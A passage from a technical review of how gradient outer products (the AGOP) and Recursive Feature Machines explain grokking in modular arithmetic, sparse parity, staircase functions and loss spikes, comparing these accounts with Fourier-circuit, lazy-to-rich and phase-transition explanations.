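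The corrected matrices were not fed back into the RFM run, so the improvement came from information already in the unfinished matrices. Part of the delay before the jump is therefore the time RFM takes to remove irregularities from a pattern already present. The improvement is stronger evidence of hidden progress than AGOP alignment because it reflects the matrix's effect on new predictions rather than its resemblance to a later matrix.

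Random stripes also help neural networks. Networks trained with transformed inputs on 17.5% of the pairs modulo 61, or about 650 examples, reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs, soon after fitting the training data. Networks with ordinary one-hot inputs had not reached 100% after 3,000 epochs.

### Penalising the AGOP

Earlier researchers had argued that networks need weight decay to grok modular arithmetic. Mallinar and colleagues tested whether a penalty on the AGOP could replace weight decay. They added 0.001 times the trace of the AGOP to the training loss. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so the penalty discourages outputs that are very sensitive to the inputs.

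The network had 512 hidden units and was trained with plain SGD on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 61. Without regularisation, test accuracy did not reach 100%. With either the AGOP penalty or a weight decay of 0.00001, the network grokked and reached 100%.

Mallinar and colleagues had expected this from the Neural Feature Ansatz. Weight decay on the first layer penalises ‖W₁‖², which equals the trace of W₁ᵀW₁. If W₁ᵀW₁ is proportional to G, weight decay is the same as a penalty on the trace of G, up to a constant. But in these networks they compare W₁ᵀW₁ with the square root of G. The trace of G^(1/2) is the sum of the square roots of G's eigenvalues, so penalising it is different from penalising the trace of G.

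The result can also be explained without the ansatz. Since G = W₁ᵀKW₁, where K is the gradient outer product at the hidden units, shrinking the weights is one way to reduce the trace of G. The experiment is good evidence that limiting the output's sensitivity can lead to grokking, but only weak evidence that the NFM and AGOP match.

### The Fourier Multiplication Algorithm

Earlier studies had argued that networks solve modular addition by representing numbers as rotations. Modulo p, the number a corresponds to a rotation by a/p of a full circle. Doing one rotation after another adds their numbers, and a full circle is the same as no rotation, just as p is the same as 0.

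Complex numbers provide a way to calculate with rotations, because multiplying two points on the unit circle adds their angles. Let ω = e^(−2πi/p), which is one p-th of a clockwise turn, so that ωᵖ = 1. The discrete Fourier transform turns the one-hot vector for a into the list

(1, ωᵃ, ω²ᵃ, …, ω^((p−1)a))

up to a constant factor. The entries represent the same number at different frequencies. At frequency 2, for example, every turn is twice as large.

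The Fourier Multiplication Algorithm has three steps:

1. Take the transforms of both numbers.
2. Multiply them entry by entry.
3. Compare the result with the transform of each possible answer, and score each answer by how well it matches.

For 1 + 2 modulo 3, the transforms of 1 and 2 are (1, ω, ω²) and (1, ω², ω⁴). Their elementwise product is (1, ω³, ω⁶), which is (1, 1, 1) because ω³ = 1. This is the transform of 0, the correct answer.

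To score an answer, we multiply each entry of the result by the complex conjugate of the matching entry in the answer's transform, then average the products. Multiplying by the conjugate reverses the rotation, so every product is 1 when the answer is correct. The correct answer here is 0, and its score is (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1. The answers 1 and 2 each score 0 because their three products are equally spaced around the unit circle and add up to zero.

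Mallinar and colleagues use every frequency, while the algorithm in earlier work can use a subset.

### Circulant matrices and Fourier transforms

The simplest circulant matrix that moves anything is the one-place shift. For p = 3, it is

S = [0 1 0; 0 0 1; 1 0 0]

Multiplying the vector (1, ω, ω²) by S gives (ω, ω², 1). This is ω times the original vector, because ω·ω² = ω³ = 1. The vector is therefore an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue ω, which means that shifting this wave by one place only changes its phase.

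Every 3 × 3 circulant matrix has the form c₀I + c₁S + c₂S², so it has the same eigenvectors as S. Its eigenvalue for (1, ω, ω²) is c₀ + c₁ω + c₂ω². The same holds for any p, so multiplying by a circulant matrix scales each frequency separately. A kernel with circulant blocks in M can therefore work with the Fourier transforms of the numbers, although RFM never computes a transform explicitly.

### What Theorem 5.1 proves

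Mallinar and colleagues prove, in their Theorem 5.1, that a kernel with the right circulant matrices carries out the Fourier Multiplication Algorithm for subtraction. The theorem gives each possible answer ℓ its own quadratic kernel, with the matrix

M_ℓ = [0 S^ℓ; (S^ℓ)ᵀ 0]

and fits it without ridge regularisation to all p² pairs. If u and v are the two halves of the input, the resulting score for the answer ℓ is

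f_ℓ = uᵀS^(−ℓ)v

When u and v are the one-hot vectors for a and b, this formula equals one entry of S^(−ℓ), which is 1 if a − b = ℓ and 0 otherwise. The Fourier transform turns multiplication by S^(−ℓ) into separate multiplications at each frequency, so the same formula describes the algorithm. The proof for addition reverses the row order in one factor, and the results for multiplication and division follow after reordering by discrete logarithm.

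Strictly, the formula for f_ℓ is exact only for one-hot inputs. For other inputs, solving for the kernel's weights leaves an additional term,

(|u|² + |v|² − 2s_u s_v) / (2p + 2)

where s_u and s_v are the sums of the entries of u and v. This term is zero for one-hot inputs. It is also the same for every ℓ, so it never changes which answer has the highest score.

The behaviour on other inputs matters because the theorem assumes that the training data include every pair. Any model that fits the data will therefore answer every question correctly. Infinitely many functions fit the data, and they differ only on inputs that aren't one-hot, such as (0.5, 0.5, 0), which doesn't represent a single number. The theorem shows that this kernel extends to such inputs in essentially the same way as the algorithm that earlier studies attributed to neural networks.

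The theorem doesn't explain how RFM generalises from part of the table. It assumes the circulant matrices instead of deriving them from AGOPs, and it uses a separate matrix for each answer, while RFM learns one matrix for all answers. Mallinar and colleagues conjecture that the implicit Fourier representation lets RFM learn from only part of the table.

There is a similar gap for neural networks. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that Fourier features could solve modular addition even if training never found them. It studies two-layer networks trained on data with some corrupted labels, and tries to use the largest terms in the gradient to derive the frequencies the networks learn from the statistics of the training data.

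## Do they account for other sudden changes in learning?

Gradient outer products explain some sudden changes in learning better than others. The clearest case outside modular arithmetic is the staircase function, where a model's derivatives identify the relevant inputs while its predictions are still poor. For sparse parity, the published AGOPs come from fully trained models, so they don't show how the AGOP changed during training. For spikes in the training loss, the only evidence is a correlation between the AGOP and test error.

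### Sparse parity

In a sparse parity task, every input coordinate is 1 or −1 (up to scaling), and the label is the sign of the product of k of the d coordinates. With k = 4, the label might be the sign of x₁x₂x₃x₄. Knowing three or fewer of these four coordinates doesn't help predict the label. With d = 50, there are 230,300 possible groups of four.

The EGOP of x₁x₂x₃x₄ follows the same pattern as that of x₁x₂, with four 1s on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

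Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested RFM, which repeatedly refits a kernel after reweighting the inputs by the AGOP, on parities with d = 50. They ran five rounds with a Gaussian kernel, using 500 training examples for k = 2, 5,000 for k = 3 and 50,000 for k = 4. In each case, the learned matrix was concentrated on the relevant coordinates. Using FACT instead of the AGOP gave very similar matrices.

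With only 25,000 examples for k = 4, the FACT version went through a sharp transition, like the one that occurs when a neural network learns this task. Boix-Adsera and colleagues report the transition only for FACT, so their result doesn't show how the AGOP changes around the jump. The FACT version also became unstable if it kept running after converging, and they leave the reason as an open question.

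A gradual change in the matrix M could cause a sudden change in learning. When each coordinate is 1 or −1, a Gaussian kernel is a weighted sum over all products of coordinates. If M is diagonal with small entries, the relative weight on x₁x₂x₃x₄ is approximately proportional to M₁₁M₂₂M₃₃M₄₄. Doubling these four entries multiplies that weight by about 16 but leaves the weight on a product of four irrelevant coordinates unchanged. Kernel regression fits heavily weighted products most easily, so the next fit should depend more on x₁x₂x₃x₄, which raises the four entries again.

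### Input feature selection in networks

*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar feedback in neural networks, called input feature selection. All hidden units receive the same errors, but a unit whose weights already fit the target slightly better gets larger updates. As it improves, the errors shrink for every unit, and weight decay comes to dominate in the units that fit less well.

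In one experiment, ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 512 units were trained on a parity of k = 4 out of d = 35 coordinates, using gradient descent with weight decay and added noise. The correlation between the network's output and the target stayed at zero until the training set reached a critical size, then rose abruptly. Above that size, only 9 of the 512 units correlated strongly with the target. Those 9 had much larger weights on the four relevant coordinates than on the other 31.

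To check that this selection matters, they compared two theories. The first treats each unit as responding only to the average of the others. It predicts the onset of learning but greatly underestimates the improvement that follows. The second also lets the strength of weight decay vary by coordinate, so coordinates with larger weights are penalised less and can grow further. It closely reproduces the networks' test error across a range of training set sizes and noise levels.

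The second theory closely resembles running RFM with the diagonal of the NFM in place of the AGOP. Its penalty on each input coordinate is approximately one divided by that coordinate's mean squared weight, and weakening the penalty has the same effect as scaling up that input.

Göring and colleagues prove that, in the second theory, the noise level at which learning becomes possible depends on k but not on d. Göring, Nam and colleagues use this result in *How feature learning breaks the curse of dimensionality in isotropic data* to explain why networks can learn such targets even though their tangent kernels need on the order of dᵏ examples. The 2025 proof assumes unlimited data and that the relevant coordinates start with a small advantage, so it explains how that advantage grows but not where it comes from.

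Their theory describes networks at the end of training, so it predicts a jump as the amount of training data increases, not as training continues. It also concerns weights rather than input gradients. If a few specialised units dominate the output, the AGOP should concentrate on the same four coordinates, but this is an inference they did not measure.

### Staircase functions

Parity is hard because the relevant coordinates give no separate hints. A staircase function does provide them. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*, use the example

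f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

The model learns x₁ and x₂ from the first two terms. Once it relies on them, x₃ is the only coordinate in the third term that it hasn't learned, and after it learns x₃, only x₄ is left to learn in the last term.

The leap complexity of a function is the largest number of new coordinates that a learner must find at once when it learns the terms in the best order. It is 1 for this staircase, 2 for x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, and k for a parity of k coordinates.

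Each step makes the next one easier by raising weights in the kernel. Suppose each coordinate contributes a factor of 0.01 to the weight of any product that contains it. The weight on x₁x₂x₃ is then 0.000001, the same as for any other product of three coordinates. If the first round raises the factors for x₁ and x₂ to 0.5, the weight on x₁x₂x₃ becomes 0.0025, which is 2,500 times as large. The weight on x₁x₂x₃x₄ is still 0.000025, but it rises to 0.00125 once the factor for x₃ also reaches 0.5.

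Zhu and colleagues use a version of RFM that keeps only the diagonal of the AGOP. It draws new training examples in each round, adds a small constant to every diagonal entry, and rescales the entries to keep their total fixed. The constant lets the algorithm recover a relevant coordinate whose first estimate was close to zero. They found these changes essential for learning staircase functions, so their results may not apply to ordinary RFM.

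For inputs of 1 and −1, they prove how the diagonal after the first fit depends on the number of examples. In the EGOP, each coordinate's diagonal entry is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that contain it. For the staircase, these entries are 3, 3, 2 and 1, and 0 for the irrelevant coordinates. But with slightly more than d examples, the first fit gives approximately 1, 1, 0 and 0, because it reflects only the terms with a single coordinate. With slightly more than dᵖ examples, it reflects all terms with up to p coordinates.

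They also prove that the loop learns the whole function in a fixed number of rounds if each round has slightly more than d^(L−1/2) examples, where L is the leap complexity. For a parity with k = 4 and d = 50, that is about 880,000 examples, ignoring constants. Boix-Adsera and colleagues needed only 50,000, so the formula is a better guide to how the number of examples needed grows with d than to where the jump occurs.

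In the experiments, the derivatives of a kernel fit identified relevant coordinates with far fewer examples than accurate prediction required. For the target x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ with d = 200, the squared derivatives of a single fit identified the three relevant coordinates with about 24 examples, averaged over five runs. The same kind of fit still had a large test error with 40,000 examples. On the longer staircase with d = 500 and about 270 examples per round, a single fit identified only x₁ and x₂, and later rounds also identified x₃ and x₄.

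To test the full matrix, Zhu and colleagues rotated the inputs at random, so that each relevant direction mixed many coordinates. A full-matrix version of the loop gradually found these directions, but it needed more data and about 40 rounds instead of 10. They conjecture that many of their theorems extend to this case. They also repeated the experiments using 200 randomly chosen pixels from CIFAR-10 photographs as inputs, and the loop and neural networks did about equally well. The labels still came from the staircase formula, so this test shows that the method can handle realistic inputs, but not that natural tasks have a staircase structure.

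### The order in which directions emerge

*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* makes a more specific prediction about order, for networks trained layer by layer from very small weights. If zᵢ is a layer's input for example i and yᵢ is the label, the relevant matrix is

C = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ

The matrix C contains the labels and the layer's inputs but no derivatives of the model, so it is not a gradient outer product. Early in training, a unit's weights along an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue λ change approximately in proportion to e^(cλt), where t is time and c varies randomly between units. Since c can be positive or negative, the directions with the largest absolute eigenvalues emerge first. If cλ is 2 for one direction and 1 for another, then by t = 3 the first has grown about 400-fold and the second 20-fold. To emerge, a direction also needs an eigenvalue above the noise caused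 by limited data.

Depth can make more terms learnable. An example is y = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ with inputs of 1 and −1. With enough data, the first layer's C has non-zero entries only for the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4), because the four-way product's contribution to every entry averages to zero. If the layer's outputs then include x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, the four-way product is a product of two features in the next layer. For a parity of four coordinates, which lacks the two simpler terms, C is zero and the process cannot start.

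The paper also turns this theory into a training procedure and applies it to distinguishing animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. The procedure matched or beat early layer-by-layer gradient descent when data or training time was limited, and its features resembled those that gradient descent finds early in training. These results come from real images, but they are evidence about early features rather than later jumps in ability.

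### Spikes in the training loss

The training loss sometimes spikes and then quickly returns to its earlier level. *Catapults in SGD* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) attributes these spikes to learning rates that are too large for the current curvature of the loss.

A model with two weights, a and b, illustrates the mechanism. Its output is f = ab, the correct answer is 0, and the loss is ½f². Near the minimum, the steepest curvature is a² + b², and a learning rate above 2/(a² + b²) makes each step overshoot by more than the error it corrects. With a = 2 and b = 0.1, this threshold is about 0.50. At a learning rate of 0.6, the output grows in size from 0.2 to 0.57 over four steps, changing sign at each step, and the loss rises eightfold.

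If the curvature were fixed, the loss would grow without limit. But here the large errors also change the weights, which reduces a² + b². After eight steps, a² + b² has fallen from 4.0 to 2.4 and the critical learning rate has risen to 0.84. Training is stable again, and the loss is about a third of its starting value.

In a larger network, the curvature is approximately determined by the tangent kernel, whose entry for two examples is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights. Usually only its few largest eigenvalues are large enough to cause overshooting. Zhu and colleagues trained a five-layer network on 128 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of 6, above the critical value of 3.6. The loss spiked in the top five eigendirections but kept falling in the others, which explains the fast recovery.

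With SGD, each batch has its own critical learning rate, which varies more from batch to batch when batches are small. In three kinds of network, the learning rate exceeded the current batch's critical rate in about 95% to 97% of the steps where the training loss rose.

To connect spikes with features, Zhu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the trained network's AGOP and the target's EGOP. They call this "AGOP alignment", although in the work on modular arithmetic the term means similarity to the finished model's AGOP. Their synthetic targets included x₁x₂ and a four-step staircase. For real images, where the true function is unknown, they used the AGOP of a state-of-the-art model in place of the EGOP. The table shows the results for one synthetic target.

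| Batch size | 5 | 10 | 50 | 2,000 (all the data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target's EGOP | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Test loss | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Smaller batches also produced more catapults. The same pattern held on CelebA, SVHN and other image datasets. Zhu and colleagues could also trigger several catapults in full-batch training by repeatedly raising the learning rate. Again, more catapults went with higher similarity and lower test error.

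Two further experiments support their explanation. When they cut the learning rate to a twentieth, which should prevent catapults, the batch size had little effect on test error. When the target depended on every input direction, catapults no longer improved the similarity or the test error, as one would expect if they help by concentrating the model on a few relevant directions.

But a lower learning rate changes much more about training than the number of spikes. Beaglehole and colleagues also note that a network that has learned enough about its target should have an AGOP close to the target's EGOP, so the similarity could be a result of better learning instead of its cause. The experiments compare networks with different numbers of catapults, so they don't show whether the AGOP changes during a spike or in the calmer training that follows.

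### A shared mechanism and larger models

In both sparse parity and staircase functions, a weak signal in the right directions can strengthen itself. Giving a relevant input more weight makes the terms that contain it easier to fit, and fitting them makes the model more sensitive to that input. The signal comes from the simpler terms in a staircase function, but depends on small chance advantages or a large amount of data in sparse parity. Catapults fit this description less well. During a spike, an error grows along a steep direction in weight space, and Zhu and colleagues have shown experimentally, but not derived, that the input directions improve as a result.

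The evidence for self-strengthening features comes mainly from small tasks with known targets. The catapult experiments extend the link between the AGOP and test error to real photographs, but they don't test whether features strengthen themselves.

Language models can also change abruptly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) studies a small GPT-style model as it learns to produce text one character at a time. It finds a distinct transition early in training by looking together at average word length, the numbers of correct and incorrect words, and vocabulary diversity. These measures describe the model's text, not the directions in its input or hidden layers that affect the output.

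*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) comes closer to a test. It defines a gradient outer product for each layer and training step of a language model, averaged over selected positions in a set of evaluation texts. But it uses the gradient of the next-token loss, so its matrix is the one in the equivariant NFA, not the AGOP of the model's outputs. Using the loss takes much less compute because it requires one gradient per position instead of one for every vocabulary token at each position.

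Sudden changes are harder to interpret when the matrix is built from loss gradients, because a position contributes almost nothing to it once the model confidently predicts the correct token. The matrix could change abruptly just because errors have disappeared, even if the outputs are still sensitive to the same directions. No published study appears to have tracked the AGOP of a language model's outputs through a sudden gain in ability.

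## Is the matrix a cause of grokking or a sign of it?

Mallinar and colleagues claim that sudden generalisation in modular arithmetic "arises entirely from feature learning". For Recursive Feature Machines (RFMs), this is nearly true by construction, because the feature matrix M is all that passes from one round to the next. The claim is much stronger for neural networks. Gradient descent never computes the AGOP, so the matrix can't itself drive training and at most describes the features that do.

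### The AGOP of an ideal solution

A short calculation, which is not from a published source, shows why stripes in a trained model are weak evidence of cause. Let u and v be the one-hot halves of the input, and score each possible answer ℓ by

f_ℓ(u, v) = Σ u_a v_b − (1/p) s_u s_v

The sum runs over all a and b with a + b = ℓ modulo p, and s_u and s_v are the sums of the entries of u and v. On one-hot inputs, the right answer scores 1 − 1/p and every other answer scores −1/p. This is the Fourier Multiplication Algorithm with the same amount subtracted from every answer's score, so the same answer still scores highest.

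At the training pair (a₀, b₀), the derivative of f_ℓ with respect to u_a is 1 − 1/p if ℓ = a + b₀ and −1/p otherwise. The derivative with respect to v_b is 1 − 1/p if ℓ = a₀ + b and −1/p otherwise. Multiplying the two and adding over all ℓ gives 1 − 1/p if a − b = a₀ − b₀, and −1/p if not. Averaging over the training pairs then gives the entries of the off-diagonal block C:

c(a − b) = (share of training pairs whose difference is a − b) − 1/p

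The entry depends only on a − b, so C is circulant for any training set. The same steps give I − J/p for the diagonal blocks, where J is the matrix of ones.

For example, take p = 3 and the training pairs (0,0), (1,1), (0,1), (2,0) and (1,2). Their differences modulo 3 are 0, 0, 2, 2 and 2, so the shares for differences 0, 1 and 2 are 2/5, 0 and 3/5. Subtracting 1/3 from each share gives stripes of 1/15, −1/3 and 4/15.

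These stripes reflect which pairs happen to be in the training set. If we averaged over all p² pairs, every difference would have a share of 1/p and C would be zero, although the solution would be the same. With a random half of the pairs modulo 61, a typical stripe is only about 0.002 from zero, compared with 0.98 on the main diagonal of the whole matrix. Circulant deviation doesn't show how small the stripes are because it divides by the size of C.

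Leaving out one group of pairs can make a single stripe dominate. If we train on every pair modulo 61 except those of the form (a, a), the difference 0 has a share of 0 and every other difference has a share of 1/60. The ideal solution then has −1/61 on one stripe and 1/3,660 on all the others.

The calculation does not cover every correct solution, because the AGOP depends on how the scores change between one-hot inputs. Adding u₀(u₀ − 1) to one of the scores does not change any answers, since the term is zero when u₀ is 0 or 1. But its slope at those points is −1 or 1, which is enough to disrupt the striped pattern.

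### Evidence from interventions

This solution has circulant blocks however a model reaches it, so only interventions can show whether the matrix is a cause of grokking. For kernels, the evidence from interventions is good. Building random stripes into the inputs lets an ordinary kernel generalise, and making the matrix of a partly trained RFM exactly circulant lowers the model's test error. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* reports that imposing structure on the features restores generalisation when the symmetry of the training set would otherwise prevent it.

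The interventions on networks are less specific. Random stripes speed up learning, but they also change the input the network receives. The AGOP penalty of Mallinar and colleagues limits the output's overall sensitivity without adding or removing stripes. GrokAlign, a form of Jacobian regularisation, does the same. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026), it reduced the average time to grok an XOR task from 148 epochs to 97 over ten random starts. A more direct test would be to penalise the stripes during training and check whether the network still groks.

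### What the progress measures can show

AGOP alignment compares the matrix at each round with the final one, and almost any process that settles down gets closer to its own endpoint. Even a random walk, which never settles, becomes more aligned with its final position. In many dimensions, its cosine similarity with that position is about √(t/T) after t of T steps, so it reaches 0.5 a quarter of the way through and 0.71 halfway. A gradual rise in AGOP alignment is evidence that the features change before test accuracy does, but not that the early changes are useful.

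Circulant deviation avoids this problem because its target doesn't depend on the run, but it requires knowing the pattern in advance.

Mallinar and colleagues point out that earlier measures of hidden progress also work only in hindsight, because they require either a fully trained model or an understanding of the algorithm it learned. They think this is partly why emergence is hard to predict, since other tasks may have structure that nobody knows how to reveal.

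Mallinar and colleagues also use their results to answer Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), who argued that sudden abilities may be a "mirage" produced by all-or-nothing measures such as accuracy. In the RFM runs, test loss was also flat at first, even though it is a continuous measure. But Mallinar and colleagues accept that the sharp threshold in the amount of training data may be a mirage, because test loss improved gradually as they added data.

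Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, use a measure that needs neither the finished model nor a known pattern. At intervals during training, they use ridge regression on the training pairs to fit a new output layer to the network's hidden features, then test it on held-out pairs. They never put this layer into the network. In networks with one hidden layer, trained on addition modulo 31, the refitted layer reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network did.

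Part of the delay in these networks is therefore the time the output layer takes to adjust to the features. RFM has no such delay because it refits its predictor in every round. The equivalent measure for RFM is its ordinary test accuracy, which stays near zero while the stripes form.

### Training loss in networks

RFM's training loss is zero in every round, so changes in training loss can't explain the jump in test accuracy. Mallinar and colleagues note that the two can't be separated this way in networks trained by SGD, because training stops when the loss reaches zero.

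However, held-out accuracy can rise without the training loss falling. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used polar updates scaled to a fixed length for the hidden layer and ordinary gradient steps of fixed length for the output layer, so the weights kept moving even when the gradient was small. In all 20 runs, over a window of 7,500 updates chosen in advance, the networks classified every training pair correctly and the training loss varied by less than 8%. Over the same window, held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%, and the share of variation in the hidden features that depends only on a + b rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. In a one-block transformer, the training loss increased as held-out accuracy approached 100%.

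They also prove that this can happen in wide enough networks with one hidden layer, for any prime p of at least 101. Held-out accuracy goes from zero to one while the loss stays within 0.0201 of log p, the loss from guessing at random. The theorem assumes specially constructed starting weights and a structured training set containing nearly half the pairs.

A falling training loss is therefore not necessary for late generalisation in networks. But the gradient of the loss still determines the direction of every step, so these experiments can't rule out the loss as a cause, as RFM does. They also measure hidden features, not the AGOP.

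### Where RFM and networks differ

On clean data, RFMs and networks both solve modular arithmetic and have similar matrices. In *K-Inverse-RFM*, a master's thesis at the University of California San Diego, Gil Pasternak tested whether they still perform alike when the data are noisy, unbalanced or harder to read. All the experiments described here used arithmetic modulo 61.

Networks and RFM differed most when some training labels were wrong. Pasternak corrupted between 2% and 32% of the labels. The networks' test accuracy stayed above 80%, while RFM's fell steeply. With 32% of labels corrupted, RFM's accuracy was 68 percentage points lower.

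To locate the problem, Pasternak fitted a Laplace kernel to the outputs of a trained network's first hidden layer. With features from a network trained at 16% noise, the kernel was almost perfect at every noise level and did better than the network. Random stripes also helped considerably. Kernel regression can therefore work well despite many wrong labels if it starts with good features, but RFM's loop doesn't find those features in noisy data.

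Unbalanced data caused similar problems. When Pasternak drew the training pairs with replacement, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, RFM's accuracy dropped sharply, even when every pair was equally likely to be drawn. Networks were much less affected. Follow-up tests showed that repetition itself did little harm, and that RFM's accuracy increased almost linearly with the number of distinct pairs. In seven tests on multiplication that left out a whole category of pairs, such as those with odd numbers, the network did better than RFM in six.

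For the harder encoding, Pasternak represented each number by its remainders after division by three smaller numbers, such as 3, 5 and 7. This reduced the input from 122 entries to 42. With this encoding, networks generally did better than RFM, but both did badly on several tasks. A kernel using the network's first-layer features still did worse than the network, so first-layer features explain only part of the gap.

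Pasternak's modified algorithm, K-Inverse-RFM, makes three changes:

- It replaces the labels y with Kᵈy before fitting, where K is the matrix of similarities between training examples and d is usually −1.
- It averages the AGOP over recent rounds, giving more weight to rounds with lower training loss.
- It uses a ridge term of 0.01 instead of 0.00001.

According to Pasternak, the first change expresses each label as a combination of training examples, so different answers can share features. It also gives label patterns that the current kernel has difficulty fitting more influence on the next AGOP, because these patterns are eigenvectors of K with small eigenvalues, and multiplying by K⁻¹ gives them more weight.

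With noisy labels, K-Inverse-RFM closed an average of 64% of the gap between RFM and networks. Its test accuracy was up to 39.3 points higher than RFM's, and it was comparable to networks up to about 14% noise. When Pasternak drew pairs with replacement at equal weights, K-Inverse-RFM beat RFM by 53 points. With the remainder encodings, it beat both RFM and networks in five of six comparisons. It used a positive power d there, which the thesis gives as 0.4 in one place and 0.6 in another.

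These comparisons don't show which of the three changes is responsible. The thousandfold increase in the ridge term could matter a great deal with noisy labels, because it lets the model avoid fitting wrong labels. The thesis also reports the highest test accuracy each model reached during training, which favours models whose accuracy fluctuates.

The results suggest that features matter, since better features fixed most of RFM's failures. But they are also evidence against treating RFM's loop as a full model of how networks find those features. Pasternak compared the models' accuracy, not their AGOPs, so a network trained on noisy labels may still have a striped AGOP.

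### Fourier circuits

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains grokking by the formation of a circuit, a set of weights that together carry out an algorithm. This circuit adds numbers by representing them as rotations at a few key frequencies. The paper's progress measures are the loss when the model can use only those frequencies and the loss when it can't use them. These measures show the circuit forming while the ordinary training loss is nearly flat.

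*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the frequencies arise. Several frequencies compete within each hidden unit, and the winner depends on their initial sizes and on how well their phases match. Weight decay later prunes the frequencies that aren't part of the solution.

This account is largely compatible with the AGOP account, because a circulant matrix acts on each frequency separately. The circuit uses a few frequencies, while the AGOPs of Mallinar and colleagues have full rank, but this apparent conflict may come from a difference in architecture. According to Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, Morwani and colleagues proved that wide networks with squared hidden units, the kind Mallinar and colleagues trained, use every frequency when they separate the answers by the largest possible margin.

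In the Fourier account, weight decay removes the parts of the network that interfere with the circuit. RFM has no weight decay, but it seems to go through a comparable clean-up, since correcting irregular stripes makes its accuracy rise earlier.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found something similar in ReLU networks. It extracted the phases of the main frequencies from networks trained with heavy label noise and used those phases to build idealised networks. The original networks had an accuracy of 0.40%, and the idealised ones reached 95.8%. The right structure can therefore be present in a network that gets almost every new example wrong. Structure is then a sign that the network could generalise, but more has to happen before it does.

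### The move from lazy to feature-learning training

A network is in the "lazy" regime when it fits its data while its features hardly change, so it behaves like a fixed kernel. In *Grokking as the transition from lazy to rich training dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024) argue that grokking happens when a network first fits the training data this way and only later learns useful features.

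Unlike the AGOP account, this account has a formula that predicts the length of the delay. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan report that Lyu, Jin and colleagues found that the switch away from kernel-like behaviour happens after a time of order (log α)/λ, where α is the scale of the starting weights and λ is the strength of weight decay. Weight decay shrinks the starting weights by a factor of e^(−λt), so reducing them from α to 1 takes about that long. Halving λ should therefore double the delay.

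*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) provides newer evidence from a small transformer trained on addition modulo 117. The experiments controlled the effective learning rate, the size of the updates relative to the weights. Raising this rate again could induce grokking at any point in training, and the rates that induced grokking also made the features change faster. This supports the view that feature learning causes grokking in networks, although changing the learning rate affects the whole network, not only its features.

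Mallinar and colleagues object to the lazy-to-rich account because RFM has no lazy phase, and its features improve from the first round. They also found little sign of a lazy phase in their networks, where most of their measures began improving early. But circulant deviation for addition and subtraction improved only after a delay, as the account would predict. These networks are also a weak test of the account, because they had ordinary starting weights and the formula for the delay concerns large ones.

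### The efficiency of circuits

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma et al., 2023) describes grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises the training examples and one that generalises. The generalising circuit takes longer to learn but is more efficient, meaning it can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay eventually favours it. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, so there should be a critical amount of data below which memorisation is more efficient. This predicts "ungrokking", in which a network that has grokked loses its ability to generalise when training continues on a dataset smaller than this.

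Mallinar and colleagues argue that a general explanation of grokking can't depend on weight size or circuit efficiency, because RFM has no such circuits. But different systems can show the same delay for different reasons. For example, Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob's two-input linear classifier also improves late, and it has no hidden features. RFM may also have its own form of efficiency, since Boix-Adsera and colleagues argue that it approximately minimises a loss with a penalty on its feature matrix.

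### Phase transitions in the physical sense

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2024) applies statistical physics to grokking. In a first-order transition, such as freezing, a system moves between two clearly different states. On this account, a network's internal features should differ sharply before and after grokking. In the AGOP account, features improve gradually until accuracy jumps. The two accounts may be compatible, because a theory of the states where training can settle does not by itself describe the path between them.

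*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) links grokking to a fall in spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly the variation in a network's hidden representations is spread over different directions. The entropy falls as a few directions come to dominate. The paper accepts that grokking requires neither a neural network nor SGD, but leaves open how its theory fits with the RFM results. It also says that Theorem 5.1 shows RFM learns circulant matrices, but the theorem assumes those matrices.

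### Collapse after grokking

Generalisation can also disappear after a network has grokked. Prakash and Martin (2026) call this "anti-grokking" in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, for which they trained networks far longer than usual. In one experiment, they trained a three-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and had fallen to about 50% by ten million, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. With a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy declined only slightly.

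The average test accuracy of a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113 also fell, from 97% to 68%. The abstract describes both networks as falling "back to chance", but chance would be 10% for MNIST and below 1% for this addition task. The settings listed for the transformer don't specify its weight decay, so we can't attribute its drop in accuracy to a lack of weight decay.

To detect the collapse, Prakash and Martin randomly shuffle the entries of each weight matrix W, which removes any pattern in their arrangement. They then look for eigenvalues of WᵀW that are much larger than random matrix theory predicts. They call such an eigenvalue a correlation trap, and it can arise when a few weights become extremely large. The transformer had no traps before or during grokking and an average of about five per layer after the collapse.

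The efficiency account doesn't predict the MNIST result. Ungrokking requires weight decay and a smaller dataset, but this network lost accuracy with its original dataset and no weight decay.

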